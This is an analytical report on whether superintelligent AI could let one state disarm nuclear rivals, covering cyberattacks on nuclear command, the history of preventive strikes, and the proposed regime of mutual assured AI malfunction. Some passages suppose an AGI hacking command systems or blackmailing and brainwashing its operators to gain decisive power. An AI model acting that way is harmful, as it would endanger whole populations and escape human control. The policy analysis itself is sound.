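Pimpale argues that the main obstacle to a disarming attack has always been money. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so a country building missiles will win any spending contest against one building interceptors. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for a missile, the country building interceptors would win instead. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about a factor of ten by the mid-2030s.

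But his illustration needs a factor of 100. With a factor of ten, the interceptor costs as much as the missile, and the rival can still add decoys.

Even a tenfold cut in costs would be hard to achieve. In the accounts Pimpale uses from two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development makes up 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% mostly goes on building and launching rockets. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, it would also have to remove between two-thirds and four-fifths of the production costs, some of which are for welding and materials.

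Pimpale's best answer is that bought-in parts are expensive for the same reason as the rockets. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing. AI could reduce such costs considerably, but engineers would still need to test new hardware by using it, and a shield against hundreds of missiles would be very hard to test at full scale.

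### Attacking command systems and infrastructure

An attacker that couldn't find the weapons might try to stop anyone from ordering their use. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. A cyberattack could disable some of them much faster than anyone could build a missile shield. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken a nuclear command system, and also the most uncertain.

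The defender's main protection is having many different systems, some of them not digital. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit. Even destroying the government might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate. He opens it if he concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built its "dead hand" system so that it, too, could retaliate after losing its government.

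Fearon adds that a cyberattack would disrupt communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the enemy repaired the damage. States can also disconnect their systems from outside networks more thoroughly and give crews printed codes. An attacker would need to maintain secret access to the enemy's network for a long time, and if the enemy discovered it, that could start the war the attacker had hoped to win quickly. The attacker could test its software only on a copy of the network built from what its spies had learned.

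AI systems are already good at some kinds of hacking. In the test that led to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had solved most of the tasks at least once, which is a serious warning for companies and hospitals. But solving a task once, after many attempts, is very different from disabling every important part of a nuclear command system at the same moment, partly because a failed attempt on a real system may alert the enemy. The test is also weak evidence about networks with no connection to the internet. Pimpale himself thinks it unlikely that an AI could hack early-warning systems outright, but thinks it could confuse them or make their operators doubt what they saw.

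The same AI can also find and repair weaknesses in its owner's systems, and nobody knows whether it will help attackers or defenders more. Governments could also make the problem worse. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that states are building AI ever more deeply into nuclear command, which could link the dangers of the two technologies.

A rival's power grids and ports are probably easier targets than its nuclear forces. But a state that could shut down those grids and ports at will would have only what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance, because the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

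### Overwhelming economic growth

Superintelligence might also make one country enormously rich. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the owner of a superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. But unlike the Aztecs, a nuclear power can destroy its enemy's cities even while losing the war.

North Korea is the best evidence that greater wealth may not be enough to coerce a nuclear power. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times larger, yet they haven't been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon explains that before nuclear weapons, the stronger side could win a war between great powers even if it cared less about the result. Between nuclear powers, a conflict is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a much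 richer opponent.

The comparison has a limit, because the United States has never been rich enough to buy a reliable way of disarming its main rivals. Wealth would matter a great deal if growth paid for millions of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* therefore argues that nuclear weapons would protect a state without comparable AI only for a time. That state would have to keep improving its forces, and would eventually fall too far behind. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) illustrates how slowly such forces change with the Columbia-class submarine. The United States began building the first one in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century.

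Even a very rich attacker would have to turn its money into working weapons, which takes factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Fearon thinks a country's ability to do this depends more on the quality of its government than on its AI.

He accepts that AGI could help a country win a smaller war. If China used AGI first to improve its missile targeting, it might disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he expects AGI to favour the defender on land, because attacking troops have to cross open ground, where the defender's improved sensors could detect them.

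### Fearon's objection to an undefined superintelligence

The reply to every countermeasure described so far is that a superintelligence would find a way round it. *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compares this reply to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along.

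Fearon imagines an argument with someone who suggests that an AGI could hack a country's nuclear command system. He answers that the country can disconnect the system from outside networks. The other person then says that the AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run it. Fearon admits he has no answer to that, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among our five biggest problems if a machine could control people's minds. When the other person supposes that the AGI has a perfect missile shield, Fearon replies that bombs can be smuggled. He says only "That would really be something" when told that the AGI would detect every smuggler too.

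If we assume a superintelligence can do anything consistent with physics, he argues, we can imagine endless threats and have no protection against any of them. The only sensible policy would then be to destroy all AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build the system first would make little sense, because we couldn't trust even our own government with that much power.

Fearon finds it more useful to ask what a superintelligence could not do. It couldn't travel faster than light. If a general privately tossed a coin to choose between two lines of attack, a superintelligence couldn't know his choice until he gave the order. It also couldn't reliably predict the outcome of a complicated event for which most of the information is missing, and a splendid first strike is such an event. Thousands of machines and people would have to work correctly on the first attempt, against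 an enemy trying to mislead them. Edward Geist of RAND goes further and argues that combining all the sensor data may be beyond any possible computer, though Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

Fearon concludes that the danger of a decisive new weapon is too small to justify a frantic race or an attack on a rival's AI. He worries more that AGI will help terrorists make biological weapons and help people spread propaganda that leaves societies too divided to govern themselves.

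Rendall and colleagues are not persuaded. They suggest that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. A gorilla would think about strength and teeth, and its failure to imagine a rifle would be no evidence of how likely it was to be shot.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who concludes that a disarming strike is impossible because nobody can describe one. But a threat isn't probable just because it is hard to imagine. The gorillas in the analogy also can't retaliate. They would be much safer if they could destroy the hunter's village, even if they didn't understand rifles. Some of Fearon's limits also apply however intelligent the attacker is, because intelligence can't supply information that nobody has collected.

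His case is therefore strong against the claim that superintelligence would certainly disarm other nuclear powers, but weaker against the claim that it could. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib take a position that seems about right in a commentary for LawAI. Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligent systems would find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib write that he could be right, but they "remain unsure" because nuclear arsenals might turn out to be quite resistant.

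### How long would a lead last?

An attacker would need to finish its weapons before its rivals adapted or acquired similar AI. A short lead might be enough if progress became very fast. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, a one-year lead would equal ten years of ordinary progress.

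Theft could shorten the lead considerably. Brundage expects other states to stay close behind the United States by stealing its models, and to be limited mainly by how many chips they have to run them on. A one-year lead would shrink to three months if a rival stole the leader's model after three months. If a network for tracking submarines takes five years to build, the rival would have the same AI for almost all of that time. It may have fewer chips, but some countermeasures, such as covering roads with netting, don't require many.

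A state might even prefer to reach AGI second. Mueller suggests that China could let the Americans do the expensive work of developing it, then copy the results and put them to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could effectively use an AGI that belonged to a private company. Mueller assumes that armies and economies would take more than a few years to adopt AGI widely, so a state that got it second could still be the first to use it well.

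The leader might improve its security after the breakthrough, when its AI could help with the work, and a stolen model would be out of date if the original were improving every week. The most dangerous lead would be one that needed no new factories, such as a sudden improvement in analysing satellite images. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could open "windows" of advantage before other states had time to respond, but they doubt that leaders would trust an untested system enough to start a nuclear war during one. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply believe an AI that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

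### When the fear is mistaken

China's leaders can't see how much an American president trusts his AI, so they might take dangerous precautions against an attack that Washington has never considered. If they worry that a first strike could destroy their communications, they might let local commanders launch without orders from Beijing. If they expect to lose their missiles on the ground, they might plan to launch at the first warning, which would make a false alarm far more likely to start a nuclear war.

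In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the mere impression that a rival can locate nuclear weapons could undermine deterrence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise proposes that both technological progress and beliefs about it affect the risks countries will take in adding AI to their nuclear forces. A government could start taking those risks years before anyone had built a working missile shield.

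The effect would be worst during a crisis. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and is more concerned about two frightened governments that each suspect the other of preparing to attack. If leaders don't believe his argument that such a war is unnecessary, it might not prevent one. He recommends making nuclear forces harder to destroy, which would help whether or not the fear was justified. But Winter-Levy warns that extra warheads and decoys could look threatening to the other side and set off an arms race.

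Kreps thinks a faster race might be safer. It would shorten the uncertain years before AGI, leaving less time for mistakes. Kreps compares those years with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI arrived, governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how the other side might interpret a blockade or a troop movement. Each country could run its own system, with shared rules for testing it, so Beijing wouldn't have to rely on an American machine.

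A faster transition lowers the total risk of war only if it doesn't make each year much more dangerous. If a slow transition takes 20 years and has a 1% chance of war each year, the total risk is about 18%. If a fast one takes five years but the annual risk rises to 5%, the total is about 23%. The annual risk could easily rise, because faster progress would leave less time to protect submarines and launchers.

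Kreps's proposal also depends on governments being able to follow each other's progress, for example by tracking computing power and publishing test results. She admits that a state that discloses its progress while its rival does not may put itself at a disadvantage. If both keep their progress secret, a faster race would shorten the period of uncertainty but give frightened leaders less time to find out whether their fears were justified.

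## Historical evidence on preventive attack

Governments have faced the choice between striking and waiting before, mostly over rivals' nuclear programmes. Political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen cases since 1941 of someone targeting nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Some of these happened during a war, when the attacker had less reason to fear starting one. Roughly 30 countries have explored building nuclear weapons, and most of them did not have their nuclear facilities bombed.

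### The American atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. Its leaders knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build one, but not when it would succeed. In July 1949 American intelligence thought the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

Some people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. Between 1945 and 1948, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States and its allies should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, and should threaten war if it refused. Accounts of the period often simplify this into a wish to bomb Russia. Russell thought the Soviet government would probably give in, but he meant the threat. In a private letter of 1948, he wrote that a war would be worth fighting even if the Russians overran western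 Europe first. He later denied ever holding this view, then admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959. Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China terms once the United States is clearly winning is similar, although it relies more on promised benefits than on an ultimatum.

The Truman administration considered preventive war and rejected it. NSC-68, a major policy review from April 1950, concluded that an atomic attack would not force the Soviet Union to surrender and would leave its army able to take most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find such a war repugnant. That summer the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called publicly for a war to compel peace, and the White House disowned his speech. The air force suspended the head of its war college for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. Truman then said on the radio that Americans did not believe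 in "aggressive or preventive war".

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. This is the best evidence that a state can knowingly let a decisive advantage go without fighting to keep it. But the advantage was smaller than it looks in hindsight. In 1947 the United States had at most a few dozen bombs and only a vague idea of where the Soviet facilities were. By the time it had enough bombs for a decisive attack, the Soviet Union had some too. We can't tell from this episode what Truman would have done with a weapon that could have disarmed the Soviet Union within hours.

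### China's first bomb

The United States came closer to attacking China. According to the National Security Archive (2001), a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, President John F. Kennedy and his top advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites or sending paramilitary teams against them. His aides and CIA officials discussed the possibility with senior Taiwanese officials. In January 1963 the national security adviser told the head of the CIA that Cuba and the Chinese programme were the two issues foremost in the president's mind.

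Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would dominate its neighbours and take more risks than the Soviet Union did. In July 1963 he instructed Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about what "action" meant. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, think Kennedy wanted to explore joint political steps and, if necessary, military ones. Lawrence Freedman thinks he had nothing specific in mind and wasn't really pressing for a strike. Either way, Khrushchev wasn't interested.

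A State Department study of October 1963 concluded that a nuclear bomb's direct military value to China lay in deterring attacks on Chinese territory, according to the National Security Archive. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports the officials' reasoning that China would remain far weaker than the United States even with intercontinental missiles. Washington could expect much the same problems as before, such as probing operations, small border wars and support for revolutionaries. The study therefore recommended no change in policy, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it favourably.

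The study had less influence than The Diplomat's title suggests. Khrushchev had also refused to help, and Lyndon Johnson faced an election in November 1964. That September, he and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, but they kept open the option of destroying the sites if war broke out for another reason. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

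American intelligence was wrong again about the date of China's first nuclear test. Burr and Richelson describe a huge effort to follow the programme, and by August 1964 satellites had photographed what was almost certainly a test site. But analysts thought a test before the end of the year was unlikely because they couldn't see where China would get enough plutonium. They didn't realise that the bomb would use enriched uranium instead.

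Less than eight years after China's first nuclear test, Richard Nixon was in Beijing looking for an ally against the Soviet Union. An attack in 1964 would have been meant to prevent a threat that never developed in the way Kennedy feared, though someone who worries about China's arsenal today might reply that the threat has only been delayed.

In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. China already had a small nuclear arsenal, and the Soviet Union did not attack despite being vastly stronger.

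### Accepting the risk of nuclear war over Cuba

Rendall and colleagues give the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as the main reason not to assume that nuclear weapons make preventive action unthinkable. The Soviet Union was secretly installing missiles in Cuba that could hit Washington. The United States had more than seven times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told colleagues he thought the missiles would not change the military balance at all. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought they would change it substantially. Kennedy said afterwards that they would have changed the balance politically, because "appearances contribute to reality".

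President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If he believed this at the time, he accepted that risk to oppose a shift in power that his defence secretary considered trivial. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage would have a much stronger reason to take the same risk.

The Joint Chiefs advised Kennedy to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but he imposed a naval blockade instead. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. The decision to start with a blockade looks even wiser now, because the Americans learned decades later that Soviet forces on the island also had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

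The settlement also depended on verification, which would be hard to arrange for AI. American aircraft could photograph the missiles as ships carried them away, but if China promised to delete a dangerous model, photographs couldn't show whether it had kept a copy.

### Israel's attacks on Iraqi and Syrian reactors

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France in the 1970s. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, was convinced that Saddam Hussein would use it to make a nuclear bomb and drop it on Israel. He also believed that Israel had to attack before the reactor was running, because a later attack could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in a couple of minutes.

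The raid had very mild consequences for Israel by the standards of wars between states. Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not retaliate. The UN Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, and the United States delayed a delivery of fighter jets to Israel for a few months.

It is harder to say whether the raid worked. The reactor never ran, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources and interviews with Iraqi scientists, concluded in 2011 that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid and began a secret one because of it. The secret programme relied on enriched uranium, which didn't require a reactor. Inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War found it was far larger than foreign intelligence services had realised. Defenders of the raid answer that an Iraq with a working reactor might have had a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait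 in 1990. They may be right, but French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching the reactor, while nobody was watching the secret programme, so the raid seems to have closed the slower and more visible of Iraq's two routes to a bomb.

Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor near Deir ez-Zor in 2007 went better. Israeli intelligence had obtained photographs from inside the building, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked George W. Bush to bomb it. American analysts were confident that it was a reactor but much less sure that Syria had a weapons programme, partly because they could not find a plant for extracting plutonium. Bush chose diplomacy, and Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September.

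Olmert's government then said nothing about the attack, hoping that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would not feel obliged to retaliate if nobody announced it. Assad had the site cleared and denied that it had held a reactor. Syria is not known to have tried to build another. Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018.

The strike on Syria went about as well as a preventive strike can, in unusually favorable circumstances. Syria had one critical building, which it had built with North Korean help and could not easily replace. Almost everything it would have needed to try again had been destroyed or was in another country.

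### Sabotage and war against Iran

The computer worm Stuxnet is the closest precedent for the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect against AI projects. According to extensive reporting, the United States and Israel built it to damage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz, though neither country has acknowledged building it. American officials wanted to slow Iran's nuclear programme without a war, and to persuade Israel that it didn't need to bomb Natanz.

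The Stuxnet worm changed the speed of Iran's centrifuges until some of them broke, while operators saw readings that looked normal. For a while, Iranian engineers seem to have blamed faulty parts and each other. By early 2010 Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program range from a few months to two years, and Iran soon had more centrifuges than before.

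Then the worm spread to computers around the world, and security researchers took it apart and published what they found. Iran did not respond with force, but American officials blamed it for cyberattacks on American banks that began in 2011 and for a 2012 attack that wiped data from tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. A training run might be easier to sabotage than a centrifuge, since developers are used to training runs failing for no obvious reason. But an AI company can restore its work from copies, whereas Iran had to build new machines.

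In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran openly. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could have a nuclear weapon within months or a year. American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran was not building one, although it had a stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Israel bombed nuclear sites and killed scientists and military commanders. On 22 June American bombers attacked the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, the second of which Iran had built under a mountain to survive such an attack. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after 12 days. About 1,000 people had died in Iran and about 30 in Israel.

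Donald Trump said that the attacks had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme. In an early assessment, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that they had delayed it by only a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran stopped cooperating with international inspectors, who could no longer say where the enriched uranium was. The attacks had destroyed equipment, but the attackers now knew less about what remained. In February 2026 the United States and Israel, which still saw the programme as a threat after Stuxnet and a 12-day war, attacked Iran again.

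### What the statistics add

A few well-chosen famous cases can support almost any conclusion, so it helps to look at all the cases together. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled a dataset of every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear infrastructure. They found that states were more likely to attack or seriously consider it if the two states had fought violently before, if the state building the bomb was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign-policy interests.

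Fuhrmann and Kreps also found no sign that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation held potential attackers back. They conclude that states will accept substantial consequences if they think a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them. This supports the claim that a frightened government might attack despite the danger.

The result for past violence is the one that others have checked. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code on the original data and got the same estimate, 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so we can be fairly sure that past violence goes with more attacks, but not whether the effect is modest or huge. Fox and colleagues did not test whether the result would hold with a different choice of cases or controls, which rerunning the code can't show.

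Conclusions about preventive attack depend heavily on which cases are studied. Historians can easily count bombed reactors, but they learn of an attack that a government considered and rejected only if someone kept notes and later released them. Datasets may therefore miss strikes that a leader considered briefly and discussed with few people. American archives are also much more open than Chinese or Russian ones.

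Attackers also choose their targets. Suppose 20 hostile programmes exist, and governments bomb only the five that look easy to destroy. If four of the five attacks succeed, the success rate is 80%, but we can't infer from it how attacks on the 15 programmes that looked too difficult would have gone. Some states may have buried their facilities or given up on a bomb because they expected an attack, and a record of attacks omits these effects of the threat.

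The dataset also mixes wartime bombing with peacetime strikes. *Attacking the Atom*, a follow-up article by Kreps and Fuhrmann, counts any use of force by a state that was meant to delay another state's development of a nuclear bomb, so an air raid during an existing war can qualify. A government already at war doesn't have to worry about starting one, so its decision to strike is weak evidence of how the United States and China would behave in peacetime.

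The study's biggest limitation for this report is that it covers only attacks on states without nuclear weapons. Iraq, for example, could threaten Israel with missiles or bad publicity. The finding that potential retaliation didn't discourage attackers therefore can't be applied to a target that could destroy the attacker's cities.

### Burdette and Demelash on the race for AGI

The RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this kind of evidence directly to AI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They ask what would happen politically if rapid progress continued towards AGI, which is well short of superintelligence. They leave aside whether AGI is technically close.

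Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes a framework in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) in which the pressure for a preventive attack depends on four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well the available preventive strategies would work, how much they would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. The last variable covers both invasion and excessive demands that the rival would make once it was stronger.

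AGI scores highest on the first variable, but only on certain assumptions. The shift would be most dangerous if AGI quickly brought explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and if the first country to get them could keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, as most technologies have, a country that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to panic.

On the second variable, a preventive attack makes sense only if it would halt the attacker's relative decline with acceptable consequences. The 2007 attack on Syria met that condition, but it is doubtful at best that the 2025 attacks on Iran did. Whether an attack on an AGI project would meet it depends on how developers build AGI. If progress requires a few gigantic data centres, an attacker has targets worth hitting. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend dispersed, hardened and duplicated data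 centres, so that no small group of sites is essential. Hardening may have a drawback, however. When Iran put centrifuges under a mountain at Fordow, its enemies took the location as evidence that the centrifuges were for nuclear weapons.

AGI seems to differ most from Iraq's reactor on the third variable, the harm an attacker expects to suffer. The attacker would have to believe that it could avoid a general war, since a nuclear war would bring about the ruin it was trying to prevent. On the fourth variable, the two cases are partly alike. The United States and China distrust each other deeply, but neither government talks about the other the way Begin talked about Saddam Hussein, and the two haven't fought openly since the Korean War.

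Burdette and Demelash write that leaders might "roll the iron dice" and attack only if they believed that AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force could prevent this, and that using force wouldn't lead to general war. Very few governments have believed all of that at once about anything. This is a good reason to accept Burdette and Demelash's overall finding, based on three scenarios, that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

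*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* also argues, more surprisingly, that a state is relatively more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Most of the literature on superintelligence focuses on the opposite case, in which the country that is behind attacks the leader. An earlier draft of the paper reached the same result but referred to preventive "war". The final version refers to "attacks", which could include a limited strike that goes no further.

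The history of nuclear weapons partly supports the view that a country with AGI would be more likely to attack than a country without it. Israel is widely believed to have had the Middle East's only nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, and its attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran all served to preserve that monopoly. A country with AGI would also know that the technology works, while a country without it would be going to war over a forecast. The country with AGI might also use it to plan a safer attack. However, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from acquiring nuclear weapons. Both were much harder targets than Syria, and a Chinese or American AI programme would be harder still.

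### What would change the odds?

Specialists disagree widely about how likely advanced AI is to provoke preventive conflict. Among the works that Patell and Guest compare in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rates such conflict most likely, and a 2025 article by Burdette and colleagues rates it least likely. They differ largely because they have different expectations about what leaders will believe. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that AGI would face many of the same obstacles that make decisive victory so hard in any war between great powers. It considers preventive conflict unlikely, but only to the extent that policymakers also doubt that AGI would bring decisive victory.

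Patell and Guest use a simple model to show how a change in beliefs could matter. They call it "trampling" when a state uses a decisive strategic advantage to end another country's independence. A threatened state holds back from preventive war in the model as long as the chance that its rival will turn aggressive is no more than c/V, where c is the cost of the war and V is the harm from being trampled. If being trampled would be five times as bad as the war, the threshold is 20%.

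They also list three things that an adversary of the United States may be unsure of: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use it to trample anyone. Suppose Chinese leaders put these at 50%, 50% and 40%, with each estimate assuming that the earlier conditions hold. They then see a 10% chance of being trampled, and they wait. If AI breakthroughs convince them of the first two, the chance rises to 40% and they attack, even though they trust the United States as much as before.

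Leaders need much less certainty to order a low-risk cyberattack than to risk a nuclear war, as in the bargaining models. This fits the record well, since governments that feared Iran's nuclear programme attacked it with a computer worm more than a decade before they bombed it.

Reassurance could lower the third number if the United States could overcome the commitment problem. Patell and Guest warn that even if the leaders stay the same, their aims may change once domination is within reach. But an adversary that expects to catch up eventually needs the promise to hold only until then, so the promise may not have to be perfect.

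### From reactors to data centres

Osirak belonged to the Iraqi state, while private companies are building the most advanced AI and selling it to hospitals and banks. An attack on one of their data centres would hit customers in many countries, perhaps including the attacker's own, and might be harder to justify as self-defence against a foreign government. But rivals may see little difference between the company and the state. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. They would have more reason to do so now, since in 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

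An attacker would also find it harder to time a strike on an AI program than on a nuclear one. Begin could point to the date when Osirak would start running, and seismometers can detect a nuclear test from other continents. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. American intelligence misjudged when the Soviet Union and China would get the bomb, even though it knew roughly what equipment a bomb required. A government that can't identify the threshold for AI might wait too long, or it might attack early because it can't count on any warning.

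For its attack in Syria, Israel had to find only one building in the desert. Mazarr thinks that an attacker would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the United States or China, which neither country could do to the other without nuclear weapons. If copies of the model survived elsewhere, an attack might delay the rival for less time than attacks delayed Iraq or Iran. The chips would take longer to replace, so a strike would do more lasting damage if the rival was limited by computing power rather than know-how.

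The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, but almost every state that has suffered a preventive strike had none. The closest precedents are therefore the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet Union's threats against China in 1969. In both, a stronger state with a serious grievance carefully considered attacking but chose a lesser response. That is encouraging, but two cases are too few to rule out a one-in-five chance of attack in such a crisis.

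Countries without nuclear weapons that host foreign companies' data centres have less protection. During its war with the United States in March 2026, Iran hit data centres that Amazon ran in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Iran treated a private company's computers as a military target, though it was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Neither host country could threaten anything like nuclear retaliation.

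## Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

If every government expected its rivals to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence, perhaps none would try. This is the hope behind the regime of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to mutual assured destruction (MAD).

### The proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues think wrecking an AI project is much easier than protecting one. The most advanced AI needs enormous data centres, and no country can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles. The owner could bury it, but construction would take three to five times as long, and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Adding more chips later would be very difficult. Rivals could also interfere during the years of construction, or threaten something else the owner valued.

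"Superintelligence Strategy" concludes that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is already the "default" condition among AI powers and doesn't need a treaty. A state should expect to lose its project if even one capable rival finds the danger unacceptable. Suppose five foreign governments could disable an American project, and each has an independent 20% chance of deciding to try. The chance that at least one tries is about 67%. Having several capable rivals makes the threat hard to escape, but it also means one government's mistake is enough to start a confrontation.

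In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney complain that "default" could be a prediction or a recommendation. They point out that people currently see training an AI as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. A defender of the proposal separates the two meanings in a comment under the essay. The prediction is that states can cripple each other's largest AI projects and would have reason to do so if one got far ahead. The recommendation is that states should keep those projects vulnerable even if technology makes them easier to hide or protect.

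The threat escalates in five steps. A government would first use espionage to find out what its rival was building. It would then try covert sabotage, which the victim might mistake for an ordinary fault. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks, and then to strikes on data centres or their power supply. The last step would be wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

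A ladder like this gives the victim several chances to back down. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), adds that an attacker who isn't sure what will work can try the milder steps first. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to forestall superintelligence altogether.)

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states would have to work to maintain this standoff. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. AI powers could likewise agree not to fortify their data centres. They could tell each other in advance which projects they would attack and how, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They could also stop smugglers from supplying chips to governments or groups that might not be deterred by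 threats.

Another of their measures is to build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. This would save lives if an attack came, but it might also make an attack easier to order. In his paper for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller mentions the opposite tactic of putting likely targets near civilians so that an enemy expects a fiercer response. That is a horrible way to protect a data centre, but it shows why a remote one might be more likely to be attacked.

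Finally, inspections would help governments tell dangerous projects from harmless ones, such as customer-service bots. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to the flights that countries allowed over their territory under the Open Skies Treaty. They suggest that AI inspectors might eventually examine a developer's code on site and report only whether it complied, to protect the developer's secrets. States might also build joint off-switches. The standoff is meant to last some years while governments negotiate something better.

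### Could a rival see the danger coming?

A saboteur has to know how far its rival has got, and Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either superpower would know. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he warns that American analysts might see China buying chips for a national cloud-computing service and wrongly conclude that it was racing ahead, or might miss a powerful new design for AI models.

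Governments can count chips and photograph data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. Arnold also points out that at least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models, some at several sites. Chinese laboratories are probably harder for foreign spies to enter, although leading Chinese firms increasingly publish their models for anyone to study.

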